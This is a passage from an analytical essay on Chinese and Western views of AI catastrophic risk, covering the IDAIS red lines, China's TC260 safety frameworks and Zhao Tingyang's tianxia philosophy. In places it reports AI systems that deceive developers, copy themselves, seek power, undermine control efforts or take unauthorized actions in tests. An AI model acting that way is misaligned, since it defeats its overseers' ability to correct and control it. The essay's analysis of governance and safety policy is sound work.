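MIRI also attributes such fears to Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, but the remark it quotes, from the panel with Sanders, is a complaint that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". A Chinese diplomat could make the same complaint without fearing extinction. Xue's signature on three joint texts about catastrophic risk is better evidence of his views. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the same three.

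### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Those texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang started with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first took place in October 2023, shortly before the British summit where China and the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration. Participants have issued a joint text at each of the five meetings.

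| Meeting | The danger they stressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Five red lines, and audits to check that each country enforces them |
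| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe that could come at any time | Joint emergency plans, proof of safety before the release of powerful models, research on how states can verify each other's claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protection of infrastructure, stronger safeguards on advanced models, better evaluations |

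The Beijing red lines are the most specific thing that Chinese and Western experts have agreed on. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention;
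- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

A reader who knows little about Chinese politics can understand most of these prohibitions, but not the "red line of human security" in the 2023 white paper. "Unduly" is vague, but a laboratory can test whether a system is able to copy itself. The signatories included Fu, Xue, Yao, Zeng and Zhang, as well as the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two companies that such rules would restrict.

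The participants' plan for enforcement is more contentious. They wanted countries to have access to global markets only if their rules met global standards, "as determined by an international audit". A government protective of its sovereignty could accept all five red lines but reject the audit requirement.

Six months later in Venice, the participants proposed a policy based on the convergence view. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The term "public good" suits safety better than it suits AI itself, because a developer that stops a dangerous system from escaping protects everyone. China's 2025 Action Plan applied the term to AI itself.

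CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the first text in both English and Chinese, so their wording can be compared. In English, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In Chinese, it *will* (*jiang*) pose one, and the term for the risk, *shengcunxing fengxian*, refers directly to survival. The difference between "may" and "will" is small, since a risk is only a possibility. But the English text calls AI safety "a global public good", while the Chinese text calls it *quanqiu de gongtong liyi*, a common interest of the whole world.

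The Chinese version does not contain the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind", or anything about sovereignty, and Chinese scientists signed it. This evidence is limited, because one would least expect the party's vocabulary in a text negotiated with foreigners at an English country house. Still, it shows that an interest common to all humanity can be described in Chinese without the doctrine.

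By the Shanghai meeting, the participants thought the danger was no longer hypothetical. IDAIS quotes their finding that some current systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, then spoke at the World AI Conference. According to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he suggested that countries that don't trust each other each do their own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. They could do this without admitting foreigners to their laboratories.

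The London text fits the convergence view less well. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signatories' main warning, that people with minimal technical skill will have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They place loss of control among the challenges further ahead. Every government has reason to fear criminals with these capabilities, so this may be an easier basis for cooperation. But this fear differs from the one that both sides' warnings are supposed to share, and a government could cooperate against hackers for years without worrying about superintelligence.

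### Loss of control in Chinese standards and speeches

The clearest official Chinese text on the subject is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a technical document from TC260, a committee under China's internet regulator that writes many of the country's AI standards. TC260 issued it in September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which had called for human control eleven months earlier without explaining what might go wrong. The Framework warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power, and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

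An American researcher worried about extinction could have written that sentence. But TC260 listed the risk last of 26, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. For that group, it proposed filtering out discriminatory data and having emergency controls on AI in important sectors. Emergency controls might help, but TC260 proposed nothing designed for a system that copies itself or seeks power.

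The list also includes an item that few Western safety researchers would recognize as a safety risk. Under supply chain security, TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to obstruct development and "maliciously disrupt" the global AI supply chain. The warning about losing control does not depend on this item, but TC260 treats both as dangers that AI safety work should address.

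TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Its wording on loss of control is a little more cautious. It now says "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden leaps in intelligence (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It then gives much the same list of behaviours and the risk of AI "vying with humanity for control".

The measures are stronger, though. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. Under these principles, humans should "retain the final decision-making authority", and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that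 the update brought existential risks into policy considerations.

Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said version 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An American might well have listed national security too. "Social stability" is harder for Americans to accept as a shared aim, because Chinese officials often use the term to mean the absence of protest. Wang lists human survival as an aim in its own right, but alongside two aims of the state.

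Chinese diplomats warned about AI in vivid language before TC260 did. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind needs "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

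The Ditchley participants had also asked governments to "rein in reckless competition". The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a senior Chinese leader and a group of mostly Western scientists both saw a race between developers as a cause of the danger. Ding's explanation is easier for an outsider to accept than the 2023 white paper's, which blamed hegemony.

Xi began his July 2026 speech with questions that "we human beings" must answer. The first, how to get along with thinking machines, concerns people in any country. MIRI quotes his later call for human control but leaves out the next sentence, on overstretching national security. The omission doesn't change the meaning of the sentence it quotes, but if an American negotiator offered to sign that sentence, Chinese negotiators would probably bring up the next one.

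### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named bargains of this kind *incompletely theorized agreements*. People agree on a rule or a decision while disagreeing about the principles behind it. One person may want to protect a rare frog because God made it, and another because its skin might yield a medicine. They can vote for the same law, which works equally well if they never discuss their reasons.

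Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and four co-authors, including Zeng Yi, applied the idea to AI in a 2020 paper on cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding damages trust between the two sides and overestimate the effect of fundamental disagreement. Even where values differ, they thought, the two sides need not agree about every area of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical rule without agreeing on abstract principles. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng opened an international research network together at a conference of an alliance of science organizations "in the Belt and Road Region" (AIR Net, 2025). They have evidently found that scientists can cooperate under a Chinese political label without first deciding what they think of it.

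Keeping AI under human control looks like a good subject for such an agreement. Sheehan and Singer think the party worries that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. A Canadian scientist who endorses the same red line may not care whether the party survives, but both want a laboratory to shut down a system that copies itself without permission.

But Sunstein also recognized the opposite case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but this has not settled the argument about abortion. "AI should always remain under human control" may be such a principle. Suppose a company lets an AI system design and train its successor while an engineer approves each stage with a click. One government might call this human control and another a formality. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary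 Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writers on AI had no established definition of "loss of control" to settle the matter.

The Beijing red lines come closer to what ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had in mind. The first would require the company to have human assistance as well as approval, so a series of approval clicks would probably not be enough. Officials agree mostly on the principle, while the scientists have agreed on rules that someone could apply to a case. Evidence from the dialogues therefore can't simply be treated as evidence about governments.

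Leaving reasons out also causes difficulty when a new case arises, because people need those reasons to decide it. The two people who want to save the frog will disagree if a chemist learns to make the medicine without it. AI developers produce new cases every few months, and the participants in Beijing expected to extend their list as the technology changed. If one side wants human control to ensure survival and the other mainly to preserve political order, they may agree about self-replication but disagree about an AI system that stays obedient while helping people organize against their government.

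### Whether the scientists speak for the state

Many of the best quotations from the Chinese side come from a few professors, who can't commit their government to anything. Western scientists' signatures don't bind Washington either, but outsiders find it harder to see whose advice officials take in the Chinese system.

Some of them do have official positions or access. Fu, Yao and Xue are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. They find its leaders' claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. They also think the government backs it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority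 is innovation and growth.

*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, is more sceptical. Its author thinks many academic debates about AI governance have had limited influence on policy, and expects the new world AI organization to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. If that happens, the scientists who speak most directly about extinction could lose influence to a body that mainly helps countries acquire AI.

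However, some of the scientists' concerns also appear in the work of state bodies. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, signed the Shanghai text on deception in July 2025. The day after that meeting ended, CAICT presented its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at a session that CnAISDA hosted. The framework expanded an earlier set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies to include the risks of the most advanced AI. In February 2026, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, a set of tests for AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

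The timing makes it hard to dismiss the dialogues as a performance for foreigners, because companies have little diplomatic reason to care what is in a domestic test. It doesn't prove that the scientists caused the change. CAICT's staff may have noticed the same behaviour in the same models, and a founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, signed the Shanghai text.

TC260 has moved in the same direction, making the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for its standards work in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on agents that deals mostly with data leaks and other everyday failures. The report also covers limits on what agents may do by themselves and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of "some concern" about losing control.

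Almost none of this is binding, however. The Framework is guidance, and the companies' commitments are voluntary. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and that the government gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They add that Chinese officials can turn guidance into binding standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for such standards four months after the first Framework, and ten days after the second it invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. But the authorities' 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies contain only a brief mention of the risks of the most advanced AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes.

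Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* provides the most direct evidence of how people near the government rank the danger. It describes a long report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans across most tasks. The think tank gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. It didn't dismiss human survival or make it depend on sovereignty or development. It disagreed with Zeng and Yao about how soon the danger might arrive, and many Western officials would agree with the think tank.

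New evidence can change that kind of disagreement more easily than it can change a doctrine. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on American models took 19 unauthorized actions during controlled tests. Nine days later Dong (2026), at Tsinghua, cited the British results alongside Xi's speech in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

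## Tianxia philosophy as an account of humanity's common interest

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI without settling who should have authority over every country's laboratories. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the world's common interests will stay unprotected until there is such an authority. He set out his theory, a modern version of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), in *The Tianxia System*, a Chinese bestseller of 2005, and in a later book published in English as *All under Heaven* (2021). He has also written that superintelligent AI could end human existence, so his work combines a Chinese account of what humanity shares with the fear behind the Western warnings.

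### The world as one political unit

Two well-governed countries can still poison a river they share, because neither government is responsible for the whole river. Zhao (2009) makes a similar argument about the world in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*. In his account, Western political thought starts with individuals, moves up to communities and stops at the nation-state. The older Chinese sequence starts with all-under-heaven and moves down to states and then families, so the world is the largest political unit. He calls today's world a "non-world" because no institution looks after the whole.

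For Zhao, *tianxia* combines the land under the sky, the agreement of the people who live on it, and an institution that keeps order for all of them. An empire that conquered the planet would not qualify, because it would lack the people's agreement.

He traces the idea to the Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who overthrew the much larger Shang about 3,000 years ago. The Zhou then had to lead about a thousand tribes, some bigger than their own. They couldn't rely on force, so they designed an order that others would want to join. A central government kept the peace and controlled shared rivers and minerals, while the member states ran their own economies and customs. The central government's army was only twice the size of a large state's, so the members could overthrow the government if it became oppressive. People could move to any state they liked.

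The main principle of this order is *wuwai*, "no outside", meaning that it leaves nobody out and treats nobody as a foreigner. Zhao illustrates it with an old story about a man of the state of Jing who loses his bow and doesn't look for it, because another man of Jing will find it. Confucius says it would be better to leave out Jing and say that one man lost a bow and another found it. Laozi, the Daoist sage, would leave out the man as well.

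In a world with no outside, a reckless AI laboratory could not be one country's internal affair. It would be internal to the world.

Zhao thinks the United Nations can't do this job. He calls it an *agora* without a *polis*, a public square with no city around it, because governments go there to bargain for their own interests and nothing has authority over them. WAICO, which has no inspectors, would also fail by that standard.

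### Why coexistence comes before existence

Zhao also argues for the priority of the world from what it takes for anyone to exist. He gave the argument in November 2019 at the Free University of Berlin, where philosophers met to discuss the German edition of his second book. Zhao, Feger and colleagues, in *Berlin debates*, record it in three steps:

1. Once people had a word for "no", they could imagine that things might be otherwise, so they had to choose how to live and even whether to live.
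2. To exist is to aim at going on existing, and nobody exists alone. So existence presupposes coexistence.
3. Anyone who wants to go on existing among others should first make sure that they are safe from each other, and pursue gains only after that.

Zhao's *relational rationality* puts reducing mutual hostility before maximizing one's own gain. He thinks ordinary rationality, in which each person pursues his own interests, can't resolve serious conflicts on its own, but he doesn't want relational rationality to replace it.

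The second step is the weak one. A baby can't survive without other people, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs all other people. A state might survive comfortably after destroying a rival. Zhao answers, in the Berggruen Institute's *Can this ancient Chinese philosophy save us from global chaos*, that people who don't let others live will suffer "unbearable retaliation", but fear of retaliation works only while the victim can hit back.

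Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, made a related objection in the *Berlin debates*, that it may be rational for one party to dominate the others if it is strong enough to do so for a long time. Zhao agreed that this was a danger. He said that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and that humans are lucky to be weak. I think this is the most important concession in the debate, because neither a superintelligent machine nor a government that controlled one would be weak.

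Zhao's revision of the golden rule is easier to defend. The traditional Confucian rule is not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself, and Zhao's is not to do to others what *they* don't want. Suppose the head of an AI company would gladly take a one-in-ten chance of death in return for a machine that might cure every disease. The traditional rule lets him impose the same gamble on everyone else, while Zhao's forbids it unless they agree.

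### Confucian improvement

Confucius said that a person who wants to establish himself should help establish others. Zhao turned this into a test for social changes called *Confucian improvement*, under which one party's position improves if and only if everyone else's does too. This is stricter than the usual standard in economics, Pareto improvement, which requires only that a change make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A Pareto improvement can therefore leave most people where they were.

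Suppose two states each start with a payoff of 2, written (2,2).

| New payoffs | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | Yes | No, the second state gains nothing |
| (3,3) | Yes | Yes |
| (9,2.1) | Yes | Yes |
| (5,1) | No | No |

Zhao's test allows the move to (3,3) but rules out the move to (5,2). An economist could approve the move to (5,2), since the second state loses nothing. But the first state would then be two and a half times as strong as its neighbour, which would have reason to worry about what the first state will do next.

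The third row shows how weak the test is. Both states gain, so the change passes, even though one of them gets almost everything. Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel pointed out in the *Berlin debates* that even slavery allows Pareto improvements. It also allows Confucian improvements, if the owner gets a bigger harvest and the slaves get slightly more to eat. Zhao conceded that his principle can't guarantee full justice or equality. He claimed only that it is better than Pareto's standard and better than Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, under which any change is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers.

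He used simple sums to explain the appeal of his principle. When everyone pursues his own interest, the result may be 1+1=2, a fair division, which he thinks almost never happens. It may also be 1−1=0, where both sides ruin each other, or 2+0=2, where the winner takes everything. People who trust each other can get 1+1=3. In the Chinese countryside, for example, neighbours used to help build each other's houses and take turns bringing in the harvest, without keeping exact accounts. Each family saved the cost of hiring and supervising workers, and its crops didn't rot while it looked for help.

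Neighbours who will meet again next autumn have good reason to keep their word, but states in an arms race may not. Luise Müller, of the Dresden University of Technology, asked how such cooperation would begin, what would keep it stable, and whether it needs a central power to punish cheats. Zhao replied that he had no practical strategy but hoped for a world constitution. Pfannkuche wondered whether the new kind of rationality was needed. The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued that self-interested people should keep their agreements, because others won't deal with people who don't. If Gauthier is right, states can reach much of Zhao's conclusion without accepting his theory of existence.

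The test also has an awkward result for AI. Suppose two states are racing to build a very powerful system. If the race goes well, the leader gets 10 and the other state gets 4. If they lose control of the system, both get 0. A treaty to stop would give each state 6. If the chance of disaster is one in two, racing is worth an average of 5 to the leader and 2 to the other, so the treaty benefits both and counts as a Confucian improvement. If the chance is one in ten, racing is worth 9 and 3.6, so the leader would lose by signing and the treaty fails the test. Relational rationality seems to favour the treaty in both cases, because it puts mutual safety before gain. Zhao derives Confucian improvement from relational rationality, but the two conflict in the second case, where the test gives the leading state a veto.

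He could reply that extinction is far worse than a payoff of 0, and the treaty would pass again if extinction were given a low enough payoff. But then the fear of extinction determines the result, and the Confucian principle adds little.

### Zhao on superintelligence

Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, introduced Zhao's views to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*, whose title compares him with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence. According to Ding, Zhao's near-term worries include unemployment, AI weapons and people growing apart. Zhao also regards superintelligence as a long-term existential risk, and he proposes two technical conditions for surviving it. Humans should have practically unlimited energy, so that they and the machines don't compete for it, and an AI system should contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it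 tries to change its own program.

The second condition resembles the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but Zhao's reasons differ from the scientists'. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book on AI, that Zhao sees the danger in self-consciousness rather than in what AI can do now. A machine that could reflect on itself might rewrite its own rules and even invent a language in which to reinterpret every other program. This focus on self-consciousness may be mistaken, because a system can copy itself or deceive its developers without being conscious.

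Zhao's political condition is a tianxia system. According to Zhou, he argues that the world needs a new form of politics to control capital and power, and that only a global authority of this kind can manage the risks of technology. The word "only" is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963 with no authority above them. But they kept their weapons and went on testing underground, so Zhao could use the same example to show how little rivals achieve by themselves.

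Zhao sees technology as both useful and dangerous. In the *Berlin debates* he listed AI among the things a tianxia system would probably need, along with the internet, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and a global currency. He also said he could hear a new despotism approaching that would rule by technology. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem. In a comment on another scholar's book about superintelligence, published by Fudan University, he writes that every strategy for dealing with it "may prove ineffective". *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao, 2027), the English edition of his essays on AI, has a chapter called "Good Things Can Be More Deadly Than Bad Things".

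### Living with machines

Other Chinese philosophers are calmer about AI. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, seventeen Chinese thinkers, including Zhao, contributed to a collection on AI published in Chinese in March 2020. Song Bing, who directs the institute's China centre, edited it, and Song (2021) is the English edition. Contributors asked how AI changes the relationship between humans, nature and machines, and which human values need rethinking. Li Chenyang's essay argues that humans will lose the special status they have claimed for themselves because of AI. He still wants people to develop AI for human purposes and to make advanced systems as ethical as possible.

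Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons why fear of extinction has caused less panic in China than in the West. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists don't place humans above the rest of nature. They expect constant change, so a new kind of being is less of a shock to them, and Daoists already believe in immortals with powers greater than ours. They also teach people to look for the source of a problem in themselves first, and on this view greedy and competitive people won't build kind machines.

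Song still reports many worries about AI. Confucian scholars are especially alarmed by robots that care for elderly parents, because family duty is the basis of Confucian ethics. Many philosophers think people should guide AI, and sometimes suppress it, because it isn't a natural development.

Her first reason explains less than it seems to. People can object to being wiped out without believing that they rank above animals. Many of the philosophers she describes also doubt that machines will ever surpass human intelligence, which alone would be enough to explain their calm. Zhao and Zeng Yi, who contributed to her collection, have both warned that superintelligence could end humanity.

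Some of the more hopeful work uses the word *gongsheng*, Chinese for symbiosis, which combines "together" with a word for living and growing. In lecture slides from the Berggruen Institute, Song translates it as "co-becoming", meaning that beings who live side by side also shape what each other become. Song includes AI systems among the *wu*, the things of the world, and connects them with an old Confucian saying that all people are our siblings and all things our companions. Wang and Ma express a similar hope in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, using evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could form a harmonious society of more than one kind of intelligent being.

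If AI systems are companions, humanity's survival is still a common interest, but it may no longer be the widest one. Laozi's version of the story about the bow already extended the common interest beyond humans by leaving out the word "man".

The most developed proposal of this kind is about superintelligence. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng Yi, Feifei Zhao and colleagues argue that humans can't make a superintelligence safe just by imposing their values on it, because people won't be clever enough to check its work and it may only pretend to comply. They propose outside oversight, in which automated tools look for conflicts between the system's values and human values, and humans make the final decisions. Developers would also give the system a sense of self and empathy, so that it would care about people without being told to. Humans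 and machines would then work out shared values together, and human values would change as well.

They take part of the argument from Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. They write that an untrained AI system contains neither good nor evil, and that its developers put in both by training it on human data. Rewarding it for good answers is supposed to teach it the difference. But knowing good from evil takes understanding. They say today's systems lack this, and they think a machine can't understand anything without a self.

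Zhao fears this. He thinks a machine becomes dangerous when it acquires a self, while Zeng and his colleagues think it can't become moral without one. Zhao wants a device that destroys a system if it rewrites its own program, and they want a system that can revise its own safety limits as human values develop. Both sides draw on Chinese philosophy and want humans to survive, but they still disagree about what to build. I find Zhao's caution easier to defend. Zeng and his colleagues point out that a machine which understands people's intentions could use that understanding to deceive them, and outside oversight may fail when people need it most.

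Harmony also appears in smaller proposals. Xu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, proposes a three-stage model for building Confucian benevolence and Daoist harmony into AI: take the old ideas apart, translate them into modern terms, and embed them in the technology. *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for Governing Synthetic Minds* (2026) includes a principle of "Ecological Harmony", under which people should protect the long-term balance, diversity and resilience of the whole system of humans and machines. Under a second principle, designers should preserve trust and responsibility in relationships, for example when people form attachments to AI companions. These proposals concern how machines should behave among people, whereas Zhao writes mainly about relations between states.

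Liu and Tan (2026) explain Chinese policy through a related idea, *datong*, the "Great Union" of Confucian tradition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, they argue that *datong* is both the founding myth and the ideal of China's AI programme, and that the programme aims more at China's own fulfilment than at dominating the world. The adage about all under heaven that Xi quoted at the UN in 2015 comes from the classical passage on *datong*. But because this ideal directs China towards its own fulfilment, it doesn't establish what China would owe foreigners if its AI went wrong.

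### Where Zhao departs from the party

Chinese officials describe a community with a shared future as a community of sovereign states, while Zhao wants an authority above states. He could still be mistaken for the philosopher behind the official phrase, because Xi uses that adage and because Zhao works at a state academy and describes American hegemony as harshly as Chinese diplomats do.

According to Jiang Tianjiao's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, sovereign equality is the first of five principles in China's 2024 capacity-building plan. In the *Berlin debates* Zhao describes a future world with two layers of government. States would still run their domestic affairs, but a tianxia system would handle whatever concerns the whole world, including nuclear weapons, climate change, gene technology, AI, the internet and even human rights and duties. Officials could hardly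 accept a world authority over the last two, since the party insists that each country governs its own internet and interprets human rights for itself.

The ancient model is even further from official doctrine because it had no rule of non-interference. In the Zhou order as Zhao describes it, the central government could judge whether a member state's rulers were legitimate, supervise its social and political conditions, and send an army if it broke the common law. Zhao presents this order as a great achievement but not as his own programme, since he says the old design doesn't suit the modern world.

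Zhao's plans for making decisions don't follow the party either. Under what he calls "smart democracy", the people, a committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars would each have one vote on any question. The people would first choose what they want, and the committees would then approve or veto that choice based on their knowledge of what is possible. Committee members would be free from control by governments and political parties, and Zhao makes no exception for the Chinese Communist Party. He also told his audience in Berlin that the lack of a concept of individual autonomy had brought China many disasters.

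He isn't a liberal, however. He distrusts elections because he thinks lies and selfishness distort public opinion. He also rejects unconditional human rights. In his version, everyone receives full rights at birth but loses any that they violate in others. American civil-liberties lawyers and party censors would object to different parts of his world constitution.

### Whether tianxia would be an empire

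In 2008 the political scientist William Callahan argued that Zhao's system would replace Western hegemony with a new hegemony, in which the hierarchy of imperial China returned in modern form. The French philosopher Régis Debray raised a similar objection in practical terms. In Zhao and Debray's *Tianxia*, he asks what language the world constitution would be in, who would choose the judges, and where the capital would be. He thinks no federation has ever formed without a dominant power to create it, so a Chinese peace might replace the American one.

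Zhao replies that there would be no king, because "the system itself is king". He compares the system to Switzerland, where several language groups share a state and some citizens can't name their president. This explains who would rule, but not who would build the system. The Swiss adopted their federal constitution in 1848, after one group of cantons had defeated another in a civil war.

Zhao's own writing also gives his critics some support. *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia,天下)* describes a Son of Heaven whose home is the whole world, though he must prove by his conduct that he deserves it. Zhao's 2009 paper endorses the Confucian idea of governing the world as one runs a family. In Berlin, Gosepath objected that Confucians expect the father to know best, while the people under him may be unable to tell whether he does. Zhao agreed that hierarchy was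 a serious fault in Confucian ethics, and said he wanted to remove it from tianxia along with any dominant centre. This improves his later theory but leaves less of the old idea to revive.

Ge Zhaoguang, one of China's best-known intellectual historians, raises a different objection, arguing that *tianxia* in practice always separated inside from outside and Chinese from barbarian, and ranked one above the other. Rigby, in *Tianxia 天下*, agrees that Confucian norms of hierarchy deeply shaped the concept. According to China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025), another critic, Chishen Chang, dismissed Zhao's work as "chinoiserie". The Shanghai philosopher Sun Xiangchen told Zhao in Berlin that the Zhou order was largely a Confucian ideal that was never realized, and that later emperors practiced despotism in its name.

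Zhao defends his theory by saying that he isn't writing history. He says the Zhou invented the concept but the theory is his own, and it doesn't much matter how the dynasty actually governed. This is a good answer to Ge if the theory stands on its own arguments, but a poor one whenever Zhao uses the Zhou as proof that a world without outsiders can work, and he does say that their system kept the peace for centuries. By Zhao's own account, the system also collapsed because the centre was too weak to restrain ambitious members, and the leading AI powers would be ambitious members too.

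China Books Review finds his position less clear on the charge of Chinese dominance. He denies favouring China or authoritarian rule, but he won't concede that a China-centred, authoritarian tianxia would be so terrible. Tang (2025), in *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, worries more generally that talk of harmony can hide dominance.

Two other Chinese thinkers have tried to repair the idea in opposite ways. The historian Xu Jilin proposes a "new tianxia" with no centre or ranks, in which China would accept values that all peoples have worked out together instead of insisting on its own. The philosopher Bai Tongdong keeps a kind of ranking. In his Confucian model, people owe compassion to everyone but more of it to those close to them, and states are civilized or barbarous according to their culture and conduct, not their people's race. Xu's version is easier for an outsider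 to accept. Bai's may be more useful against a government that endangers everyone with AI, because he could call such a government barbarous. But someone would have to decide which governments are barbarous, and Chinese and American officials would probably disagree.

### How much of the theory an outsider must accept

Zhao wants his conclusions to depend as little as possible on Chinese values. In 2009 he still held that a political system is valid only if it is also a good ethical system, and he used the family as the model. Ten years later in Berlin he said that tianxia rests on political reasons, with ethics as a by-product. He also asked people to stop translating the Chinese word *he* as "harmony". He prefers "compossibility", Leibniz's term for the ability of things to exist together. Robin Celikates, another philosopher at the Free University, doubted that this would work, because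 somebody still has to say what the common interest requires, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

I think Celikates is right about Zhao's institutions but not about everything in Zhao's theory. People can accept Zhao's warning about superintelligence without sharing his philosophy. Someone who has never read Laozi can see that no country is safe from a machine that has escaped in another, and that rivals should avoid destroying each other before they compete for gains. The revised golden rule is nearly as easy to accept. Zhao derives these claims from a substantive philosophy of existence and relationships, but others can reach them through Gauthier's self-interested bargaining or through fear.

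The world authority in tianxia philosophy is a demanding proposal, because people would have to give up their own governments' final say on AI and let committees of scholars overrule their votes. International inspection of AI laboratories would be no problem under such a system, since no inspector would count as foreign. But neither China nor the United States has agreed to anything like it.

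## The case that the phrase mainly serves Chinese state power

Zhao explains who would vote on what in the world he wants. The party has never described the community with a shared future in that much detail, and sceptics explain this in two ways. On the *order-building reading*, the phrase means an international order that protects one-party rule and weakens American alliances, but officials prefer not to say so. On the *empty-label reading*, it means very little, and officials use it to show loyalty at home and to label whatever they are doing abroad.

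People often call the phrase both empty and a plan for world order, for instance by describing it as empty propaganda for Chinese dominance. But a foreign government loses little by repeating an empty phrase and could make a serious mistake by repeating a plan for world order. An American diplomat reviewing a draft AI agreement that contains the phrase would need to know which description is right.

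### An order that is safe for the party

Liza Tobin, then a China specialist in the US government, argued for the order-building reading in *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018). She compared the vocabulary of Xi's 2015 and 2017 UN speeches with what Chinese officials say and do elsewhere. She found that "democracy" between states means that all governments count as equals, elected or not, and that no country or small group dominates. "Partnership" means a relationship without a treaty duty to defend anyone. Xi said in 2017 that China already had 90 of these, and he called for partnerships based on "non-alliance". Tobin concludes that in the long run the community implies a world in which a network of partnerships around China replaces American alliances.

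She also looks at how China treats its partners. In January 2018 the Chinese ambassador in London praised a "Golden Era" in relations with Britain. That September a British warship sailed near disputed islands that China occupies, and a Chinese state newspaper warned Britain to stop such behaviour if it wanted a trade deal.

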